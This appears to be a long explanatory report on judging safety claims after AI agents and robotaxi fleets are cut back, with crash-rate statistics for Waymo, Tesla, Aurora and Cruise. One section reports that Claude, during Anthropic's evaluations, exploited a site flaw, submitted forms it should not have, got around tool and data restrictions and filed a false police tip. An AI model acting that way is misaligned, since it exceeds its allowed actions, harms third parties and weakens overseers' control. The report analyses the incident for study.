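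Liability seems a weaker explanation, because merchants already took the payments and handled returns. Accounts of the withdrawal also attribute it to poor take-up, not to wrong or unauthorised purchases. The safety claim may well have been true, but so few merchants took part that the feature probably handled too few purchases to test it properly. The claim also doesn't cover purchases that now go through a merchant's own checkout. Those include purchases in Walmart's app inside ChatGPT, which uses Walmart's payment system but may look much like the old feature to shoppers.

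### A cutback in a developer's own tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a different kind of cutback in October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms it should have left alone, and got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases were what the company calls persistence, where Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

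Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to the headline of *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). Anthropic is also changing how it trains the models.

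The restriction applied to Anthropic's own testing, not to a product. Customers lost nothing and the company didn't save money on an unprofitable service, so economics is a poor explanation. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House, so outside pressure may have contributed, but the main reason was very probably the behaviour itself. Like Waymo's withdrawal from all freeways, the suspension was much broader than the hazard, since most tests on the live web presumably caused no trouble. The suspension also didn't depend on Claude recognising which websites to leave alone.

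Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders can check little of this, because the company left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In one public case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October. They told Fortune that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, which supports Anthropic's description in that case.

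Blocking internet access is a limit in the program rather than an instruction to the model, so it should hold well if somebody sets it up correctly. But in an earlier incident, a misconfigured test environment run by another company gave a model internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The suspension also makes safety claims harder to support. Tests on copies of websites can't reproduce everything an agent will meet on the live web. If customers' agents still browse the live web while the developer's internal tests use only copies, the tests resemble actual use less than they did before. A claim about browsing that rests on tests from after the suspension needs an argument that the copies are realistic enough.

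### When a government removes the product

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal need not mean that the models had failed, because export controls limit who may receive a technology. A government can apply them to a product that works exactly as its maker claims, and may be more likely to do so if the product works very well.

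California's order against Waymo was different, because the DMV had found that the cars kept driving into construction zones. An outsider assessing a withdrawal by government order should therefore check whether the government based the order on how the system behaved or on who might obtain it, and whether the developer changed the system before it came back. If the two Anthropic models returned with the same software and permissions, the evidence for any safety claim about them was the same on 1 July as on 11 June, except that they had gone 19 days without customer use. If they returned with new limits, the cutback outlasted the order and the claim has to include those limits.

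### Running the same tasks every month

A provider can change an agent without telling anyone, so the most direct way to check for cutbacks is to use the agent. An outsider can run the same set of harmless tasks at regular intervals and record whether the agent completes each one, refuses it or asks for approval.

The tasks should cover the abilities named in a safety claim, such as reading a file, editing a calendar or filling in an order form. They should run on accounts and web pages that the tester controls. For example, a dummy shop that accepts test payments is much safer than a real one. The false tip in Philadelphia came from an exercise in which the model made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected pages, and an outsider could easily repeat that mistake.

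The wording, account type, country and settings should stay the same between batches. Saving the complete record of each run also helps, because a later reader may want to know at which step the agent stopped.

How many runs are enough? Suppose the agent asks for approval in 10 percent of runs, and the tester wants to notice if that rises to 25 percent. The usual targets are a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise when it is real (the test's power). These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the number of runs needed in each period is about:

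> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 100. If each period had 100 runs and the first had 10 approval requests, the second would need at least 20 for the rise to be detectable.

With only 20 runs per period, the chance of detecting the same rise is about 23 percent, so a tester who finds no change has learned very little. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10 to 15 percent, would take nearly 700 runs per period. Complete withdrawals are easy to detect with few runs. If an agent used to complete a purchase 95 percent of the time, three runs in a row would all fail by chance only about once in 8,000 tries. A tester making a few runs a day would have noticed the end of Instant Checkout almost immediately.

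The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful if they all happen on one afternoon from one account. An outage could spoil the whole batch, or the account could be among the 5 percent the provider is using to try something new. Spreading the runs over two weeks and several accounts reduces both problems.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A tester who compares three measures every month makes 36 comparisons a year, and about two of them will look like real changes even if the provider never changes the agent. Running a second batch before publishing removes most of these.

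| What changes between batches | Likely cause | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More approval requests | New approval step | See whether they all come at the same point, such as before a payment |
| More refusals | Narrower permissions or new instructions | Read the refusals, and look for new wording in the provider's help pages |
| Fewer completions, but no more refusals | A missing tool, or a fault in the test site | Do the task by hand on the same site |
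| Slower completions | Usage limits, busy servers or a person doing part of the work | Repeat the runs at a quieter hour |

The tester can use the results to date a change to within a batch or two, but not to explain it. An added approval step looks the same whether the provider found a fault, its lawyers asked for it or a large customer wanted more control. A rise in approval requests also doesn't prove that the agent has become safer. If users approve everything without reading it, the new step lets the provider claim more supervision but prevents very few mistakes. The tester could check this by adding an obvious error to some of the orders, asking volunteers to process them and counting how many errors they catch.

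## Recalculating the safety record after a cutback

After a vehicle fleet's service is cut back, an outsider has to work out which of the old miles are still representative of the current service. The fleet built its record over years and nobody can repeat those miles, whereas an outsider who suspects that a software agent has changed can rerun the same tasks the same day.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has driven 80 million miles on city streets at 2.0 crashes per million miles, and 20 million on freeways at 0.5. That makes 160 crashes on streets and 10 on freeways, and the company advertises the overall rate of 1.7. Then it takes its cars off the freeways. Its rate should rise about 18 percent, to 2.0, because new miles no longer include freeway driving, even though no road has become more dangerous and the software is the same.

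The human benchmark also has to match the roads the fleet still uses. If human drivers have 5.0 crashes per million miles on streets and 1.0 on freeways, they would have 4.2 on the fleet's old mix of roads. On that mix, the fleet had 60 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, and it still has 60 percent fewer on streets alone. Comparing the fleet's new rate of 2.0 with the old human benchmark of 4.2 would give 52 percent and wrongly suggest that the fleet's advantage had shrunk.

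The actual number of crashes may rise, though. If riders still make the same trips and the cars drive those 20 million miles on streets, the company should expect 40 crashes where it used to have 10. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, but streets may still be more dangerous per mile. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a study of 50 urban areas in which human drivers had 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Leaving the freeways can still be the right decision if the cars have a fault there, such as driving into work zones, that has not yet caused many crashes.

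### When a company drops its hardest driving

A cutback can also make a company's safety record look better by changing the mix of driving. According to Awan, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Those hours account for about 1.5 percent of the miles people drive and about 6 percent of Waymo's. If a fleet with Waymo's share crashed four times as often in those hours as in the rest of the day, closing overnight would cut its average crash rate by 15 percent without any improvement in the software.

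The same research compared 127 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and at the same times. It found that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes, with 189 of that reduction occurring between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. If Waymo stopped driving during those hours, it could probably publish a lower crash rate, but it would lose more than half of the safety benefit it reports.

### How much can zero crashes prove?

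A fleet with no crashes has a measured crash rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. The rule of three gives a more useful figure, a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n crashes per mile after n miles without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate r, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one crash in n miles more than 95 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, but n miles are too few to establish that.

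Aurora's trucks had driven just over 6,000 driverless miles when the observer moved to the front seat, according to Urmson. If they had no crashes, the upper bound on their crash rate is one per 2,000 miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year at that rate would crash six times a year. Aurora's trucks were surely much safer than that, but 6,000 miles were too few to show it, so the evidence had to come from the company's tests and safety case.

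By January 2026 Aurora had driven 250,000 miles with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", Overdrive reports. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such collisions is therefore one per 83,000 miles. According to Waymo's safety page, the national rate in 2022 was 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one per 300,000 miles. A fleet with that rate would still have a 44 percent chance of driving 250,000 miles without a crash. Aurora would need about 910,000 miles with no crashes to rule out that rate. It would probably need more to show that it crashes less often than human truckers on the same highways, which is the right baseline.

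An observer sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of those miles. They were also driven mostly in good weather. Aurora told Overdrive that fog, rain and high winds had sidelined its fleet about 40 percent of the time in 2025. When Aurora released software for bad weather in February 2026, it extended its safety claim to conditions in which it had almost no driverless miles.

The word "attributed" narrows the claim further by leaving out every collision that, in Aurora's own judgement, was somebody else's fault. Those could include a car running into the back of a truck that braked for no good reason. The claim also leaves out near misses.

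Research on crash reports gives some reason for caution about such judgements. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other, based on operators' own descriptions of their crashes. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes. Jang attributes them to the model following the operators' framing, and a human reader could easily do the same.

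Tesla's wording is even looser. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one notable incident per 127,000 miles, but that means little until Tesla defines "notable".

### Tesla's 14 crashes

Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by mid-February 2026, about eight months after the launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a blog post, quotes Electrek's conclusion that the cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as a normal driver. The crash rate is a reasonable estimate, but the comparison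 with a normal driver depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Even if the mileage is exactly right, 14 crashes are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. The fleet's long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 23 crashes, so the 95 percent interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

The mileage is also uncertain. Electrek extrapolated from Tesla's figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Paid miles presumably exclude driving without a passenger, although a car can crash on the way to a pickup. A comment under the blog post cites a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, who found that about 44 percent of Waymo's miles were empty by late 2025. If the same share of Tesla's miles were empty, its cars had driven about 1.4 million miles in all and crashed once every 102,000 miles.

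The comparison also depends on the human baseline, because companies must report many minor crashes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) estimates that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes its researchers examined from 2021 to 2024. If that share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles, close to the national rate. The true share is probably higher, because companies no longer have to report some of the most minor crashes. The blog post argues for a tougher baseline, on the grounds that taxi drivers crash a third less often than other drivers. Against that baseline, Tesla would be six times worse.

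A fleet's record counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the national number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Using the number of crashes makes the fleet look 1.8 times worse than it is.

None of these corrections accounts for the monitors, who were aboard for all 14 crashes and may have prevented others. Monitors can also cause crashes, though probably not many. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a May Mobility safety driver in Atlanta who fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from turning, so it hit a fire hydrant. Even if every figure is correct, Tesla's 800,000 miles therefore don't show how often its cars would crash without monitors.

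The Cybercab is a better source of evidence on safety without a monitor in the car, since it has no controls for a monitor to use. It had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Calculating a meaningful rate would require the Cybercabs' mileage and some idea of how severe the crashes were. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles and mentions five interventions by remote operators. If those interventions took place, some of the miles without a monitor in the car still depended on human help.

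### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes much better data than Tesla. Its latest results cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
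| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |

The 95 percent figure comes from about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, but even the low end is very large. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and traffic counts from the same areas. It raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would calculate that it has about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

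Waymo also weights its benchmarks toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), this raised the benchmarks by 18 to 29 percent when the company introduced it in October 2024, because ride-hailing trips tend to be in denser areas with more crashes. The adjustment is fair, but a cutback that moved the cars to quieter districts would lower the benchmarks again.

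Leaving a city could have a larger effect. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's method predicts for human drivers. Without the San Francisco miles, Waymo's own rate would stay at 0.67, but it would be 73 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent.

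### Freeways and work zones

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers. The November freeway pause therefore barely affects the published results, which never showed that Waymo was safe on freeways. Passengers who heard "95 percent fewer serious crashes" had no basis for applying that figure to a freeway ride.

The work-zone incursions would not appear in these results either, because they caused no collisions and every outcome in the table requires an injury or an airbag deployment.

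The comparison can leave out even a bad crash. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because Waymo counts only those in which something touches its vehicle.

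Waymo has a good reason for this rule. Police data leave out human-driven vehicles that cause a crash without contact, so counting Waymos that do the same would make the comparison unfair. The rule also has little effect on the totals, since only two of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI examined involved no contact with the Waymo. But stopping in a bad place is one of the main faults the article found in Waymo's driving, and a cutback may create more places where its cars can do this. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area, braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes.

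### Do outsiders agree with Waymo?

The best independent support comes from IIHS, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Its researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported.

Understanding AI's review also supports Waymo. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. Jang found a similar pattern across all companies. Automated vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers. If automated cars brake more abruptly than people do, they may cause some of those crashes, so the ratio may make them look safer than they are.

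IIHS's results for individual cities agree less well with Waymo's. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to dense districts. Waymo also argues that police in California record too few minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Underreporting can't fully explain the gap, because IIHS found 71 percent fewer crashes in Los Angeles, which is also in California. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

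Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among fairly serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as its occupied ones, its injury rate would be roughly 1.6 times as high, and its advantage would fall from 82 to about 72 percent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that it also has 82 percent fewer airbag crashes. That is a strong reply, and the advantage is large on either calculation.

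Waymo's results also pool every software version it has used without a driver. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so if a new version made the cars somewhat worse, the total would hardly change for months. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Outsiders can partly get around the pooling by subtracting one data release from the next, which leaves only the newest miles and crashes.

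IIHS's main criticism is of the federal reporting system. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage.

### Restating the claim

The first step in restating a safety claim is to split the exposure by operating conditions and supervision. Here are the invented fleet's 100 million miles and 170 crashes, divided into four groups.

| Driving | Million miles | Crashes | Per million miles |
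| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streets, nobody supervising in the car | 70 | 145 | 2.1 |
| Streets, monitor aboard | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Freeways, nobody supervising in the car | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Freeways, monitor aboard | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

With real data, the supervision column needs care. In NHTSA's crash file, Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 are listed under "None", and 455 of them are Waymo's. An analyst who filters on "None" could easily conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

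The next step is to drop the miles that no longer apply. If the company now offers only street rides without a monitor, just the first row describes its service. The human benchmark should then cover streets alone, too.

Sometimes this leaves too few miles to be useful, and it may be better to give the old ones less weight than to discard them. Insurers do this with a credibility weight, Z:

> Estimated rate = Z × the service's own rate + (1 − Z) × the wider average

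Z, the weight given to a service's own record, rises towards 1 as the service gains miles, and it is higher when services differ a lot from one another. If a new service has 1.0 crashes per million miles, the company's average is 2.0 and Z is 0.3, the estimate is 1.7. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 116 million miles to calculate weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for four cities where Waymo operates, so each city's own record counted for less than half of its estimate. The method works only if the old miles are reasonably similar to the new service, so it shouldn't be used to estimate safety in a condition that the fleet has never driven in.

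The third step is to recompute the interval. For more than about 20 crashes, the count plus or minus twice its square root is close enough. The first row has 145 crashes, plus or minus 24, so the rate is between 1.7 and 2.4 per million miles. Smaller counts require exact Poisson limits, which most statistics software can calculate, and a count of zero requires the rule of three.

Finally, the analyst lists what is now untested. For this fleet, that includes any software released since the 70 million miles were driven, and the longer street trips that have replaced freeway trips. The three rows the analyst dropped are worth keeping in case the company brings back freeways or monitors.

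Restated this way, Waymo's claim is that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in five areas through June 2026, with remote assistance available and all software versions pooled. The results don't measure safety on freeways, in snow or with the newest software alone, and they can't yet show an effect on deaths. When Waymo's cars return to freeways, the company will need new freeway miles to support a safety claim there, because the old ones came from software that drove into closed lanes.

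## Weighing the three explanations together in the Cruise case

An outsider can recalculate a company's safety record without knowing why it cut back its service. Predicting how the company will treat the next hazard is harder because that depends on why it cut back, and the most likely explanation can change as documents come out. General Motors' Cruise is a good case to practise on because the events are over. Between August 2023 and December 2024, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet, lost its California permits, stopped driverless service nationwide, went back to testing with people in the cars and lost its funding.

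### Putting numbers on a cause

Suppose a company's delivery robots stop crossing streets with tram tracks a week after one got a wheel stuck in a rail. Before looking at the details, an analyst gives safety a weight of 0.4 as the main cause, and liability and economics 0.3 each. The analyst then estimates how likely a restriction that matches the hazard this closely would be under each explanation. Engineers worried about wheels would very probably keep the robots off tram tracks, so the estimate for safety is 0.7. Lawyers might do the same, but they might just as well keep the robots off every road, so the estimate for liability is 0.3. A company that was losing money would more likely stop serving its quietest streets, so the estimate for economics is 0.1.

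| | Safety | Liability | Economics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a cut like this (likelihood) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight × likelihood | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| New weight (divided by the total, 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.075 |

The likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different cause. All the inputs are judgements, including the starting weights. An analyst who thinks lawyers choose almost as precisely as engineers might use likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the probability of the safety explanation would then be 0.53 instead of 0.70. Writing the numbers down lets someone who disagrees say which one they think is wrong, though it doesn't make the numbers accurate.

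Related clues are easy to count twice. If the company's press release also mentions the tram tracks, that is hardly new evidence, because any company that made this cut would probably describe it that way. Multiplying by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 again would wrongly raise the probability of the safety explanation from 70 to 87 percent. The likelihoods for each new clue should be conditional on the earlier clues.

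Real causes combine, but the arithmetic treats the explanations as alternatives, so the method compares them as candidates for the main cause. If two explanations have similar weights, the company may have needed both reasons to act.

### Half the fleet

Late on 17 August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, injuring the car's passenger. The next day California's DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Fortune's headline, *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023), presented the request as an order from the city. Cruise would have found it hard to refuse, because the DMV had reserved the right to suspend or revoke permits, as KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will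 Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports.

Safety is the most likely reason for the DMV's request. The agency acted within a day of the crash and tied the limit to its investigation and to corrective action by Cruise. But the limit only partly addressed the hazard. Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 times a day. Halving the number of cars might reduce that to 400 a day, but each encounter would be as risky as before. The limit also allowed three times as many cars at night, when this crash happened, as during the day.

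Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet is weak evidence of its own caution, since it may have preferred that to a suspension. Economics explains very little, because in June GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and in October Cruise was still trying to expand in San Francisco. The public knew about the crash, the limit and the DMV's reason within two days.

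### Dragged for 20 feet

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) gives the fullest account. It contains an investigation that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. The software then had to either stop the car in place or pull over, depending partly on where the impact had been. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Less than two seconds after hitting her, the car set off again,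 reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because it had detected a person underneath. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise understood the problem quickly. An engineer worked out at 3:45 a.m. that the car had probably dragged the pedestrian, and by 7 a.m. senior leaders were discussing it. Early that afternoon the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick repair. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Cruise kept running driverless cars for another 23 days.

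The decision was not absurd, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month later, estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about every 4.8 million miles. If every such Cruise collision caused a serious injury, this fault alone would cause serious crashes at 5 to 48 percent of the human rate. At the low end, a car that was much safer in other respects might still be safer than human drivers, but 48 percent is a lot for one fault. Vogt had no such estimate on 3 October, so he was relying on a general record that contained little evidence of what the cars did after hitting someone.

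### What Cruise told regulators and the public

Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and answer their questions, but not to mention the dragging unless asked. Its employees say connection problems interrupted the video when Cruise met NHTSA and the DMV on 3 October. Nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

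The successful showing and the copy of the video that Cruise sent NHTSA the same day are both fairly good evidence against a plan to deceive regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no such plan, but it interviewed no regulators, only 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. The DMV says its officials saw a video that ended at the car's first stop, and the California Highway Patrol supported this, according to CalMatters (2023). A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Whichever video the officials saw, Cruise's account was incomplete. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency asks for details of what happened after a crash.

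Cruise decided to keep the dragging from the public. Hours after senior leaders learned of it, the communications team was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Forbes apparently published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician. Cruise described it publicly on 24 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's statements would have thought this hazard did not exist.

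### The suspension and the national pause

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. In California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the service permit, the agency found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Both findings are about safety, although the second also has a legal side, because a regulator can't judge whether the cars are safe when it is missing important facts.

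Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere else, although California's order did not apply in other states. It gave NHTSA two rather different explanations, which can both be true. In an email on 27 October, it wrote that it wanted to reflect on how to "earn public trust" and that the pause was unrelated to any new incident. In the recall filing of 2 November, it began with its new risk estimate, then mentioned the DMV's decision and the wish to improve trust. Trust fits best under liability, in the broad sense of legal risk, because Cruise could not operate without regulators' permission.

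The table applies the weighing method to the national pause, adding each piece of evidence when it became public. Each cell gives the figures for safety, liability and economics, in that order.

| Public from | Evidence | Likelihoods | Resulting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None yet | | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Late October 2023 | The pause came two days after California's order and extended to other states | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.28, 0.62, 0.10 |
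| Early November 2023 | Cruise finished its risk estimate on the day of the pause and had developed a repair | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.41, 0.03 |
| January 2024 | Leaders had declined to ground the fleet on 3 October | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.53, 0.04 |

The most likely cause changes three times, and the final difference is too small to mean much. The likelihoods for January are deliberately mild because the refusal on 3 October helps to explain why the pause came so late, and the table already counts the late timing. The risk estimate could also deserve less weight than it gets here, because Cruise says it finished the three-week review behind the estimate on 23 October, the same day it heard that the DMV might revoke its permit.

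Legal pressure probably decided when Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, since the company had already kept them running for three weeks and would probably have continued without the order. The safety problem was still necessary, because there would probably have been no order without the fault.

### Remote help every four to five miles

While the fleet was off the road, The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the figure counted how often cars opened a remote assistance session. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes his explanation that the cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed help, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. He said many other sessions were quick confirmations, and that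 the cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time in total. A spokesperson put the interval at four to five miles and said there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

Those figures are consistent with one another. An assistant responsible for 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time would be busy 30 percent of the time, and one with 20 cars at 4 percent would be busy 80 percent. If an assistant cost $30 an hour, help would add $1.50 to $2 to the hourly cost of running each car. That is too little to explain Cruise's losses, though Vogt's figures exclude the people who cleaned, charged and repaired the cars.

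How often the cars needed remote help also has little to do with the dragging. The car had already begun to pull over when a three-second video reached the remote staff that night, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise said that it answered more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds, but this car was moving again after less than two. The assistants could not have braked the car anyway. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the assistants gave the cars information for finding their way and did not control them. The rate of remote help was important for judging how independent the cars were, but it favours none of the three explanations for the pause.

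### From a pause to a closure

By early November 2023, Cruise had a software repair that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, records that the company had installed the repair in its supervised test cars and would install it in the driverless fleet before those cars returned to service. Driverless service could have resumed within weeks if this fault had been the only obstacle, but it never resumed.

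The DMV first wanted Cruise to explain the crash, prove that it had tested its changes and say why it had not shared all its data. NHTSA was investigating how the cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. In January 2024, Liedtke (2024) reported a Justice Department investigation. The evidence for liability is strongest in these months. But much of the legal trouble began after the pause, so liability explains why Cruise stayed off the road better than it explains why Cruise left.

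Cruise was running supervised cars in 2024. In a letter that year about another recall, for unexpected braking, NHTSA noted that Cruise had updated those cars and would repair its driverless cars before returning them to service. California's suspension explains why Cruise needed a human driver there. Caution or the need to rebuild trust better explains the use of drivers in other states, where the order did not apply. The braking recall also shows that Cruise's safety problems began before the dragging. NHTSA had been investigating hard braking since December 2022, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

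On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis because of the time and resources needed to expand the business. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM also cited growing competition and had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* reports that GM expected to save over $1 billion a year. These sums make economics by far the most likely main cause of the closure. Cruise had also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline in Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), but that is less than GM expected to save in about five hours.

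GM kept developing Super Cruise, which steers while the driver watches the road, but this does little to show whether cost or liability mattered more. A company worried about cost would prefer a feature that its customers already use on more than 20 models, and a company worried about liability would prefer one that leaves the driver in charge.

GM might eventually have closed the business even without the collision, but the safety failure probably made the economic case for Cruise worse. Cruise was already losing money when Barra repeated the $50 billion forecast, so the losses alone had not been enough to make GM close it. The 13 months without driverless service then delayed any income and gave competitors time to get ahead. The public learned GM's reason on the day of the announcement, but still can't tell how much of the cost came from the crash.

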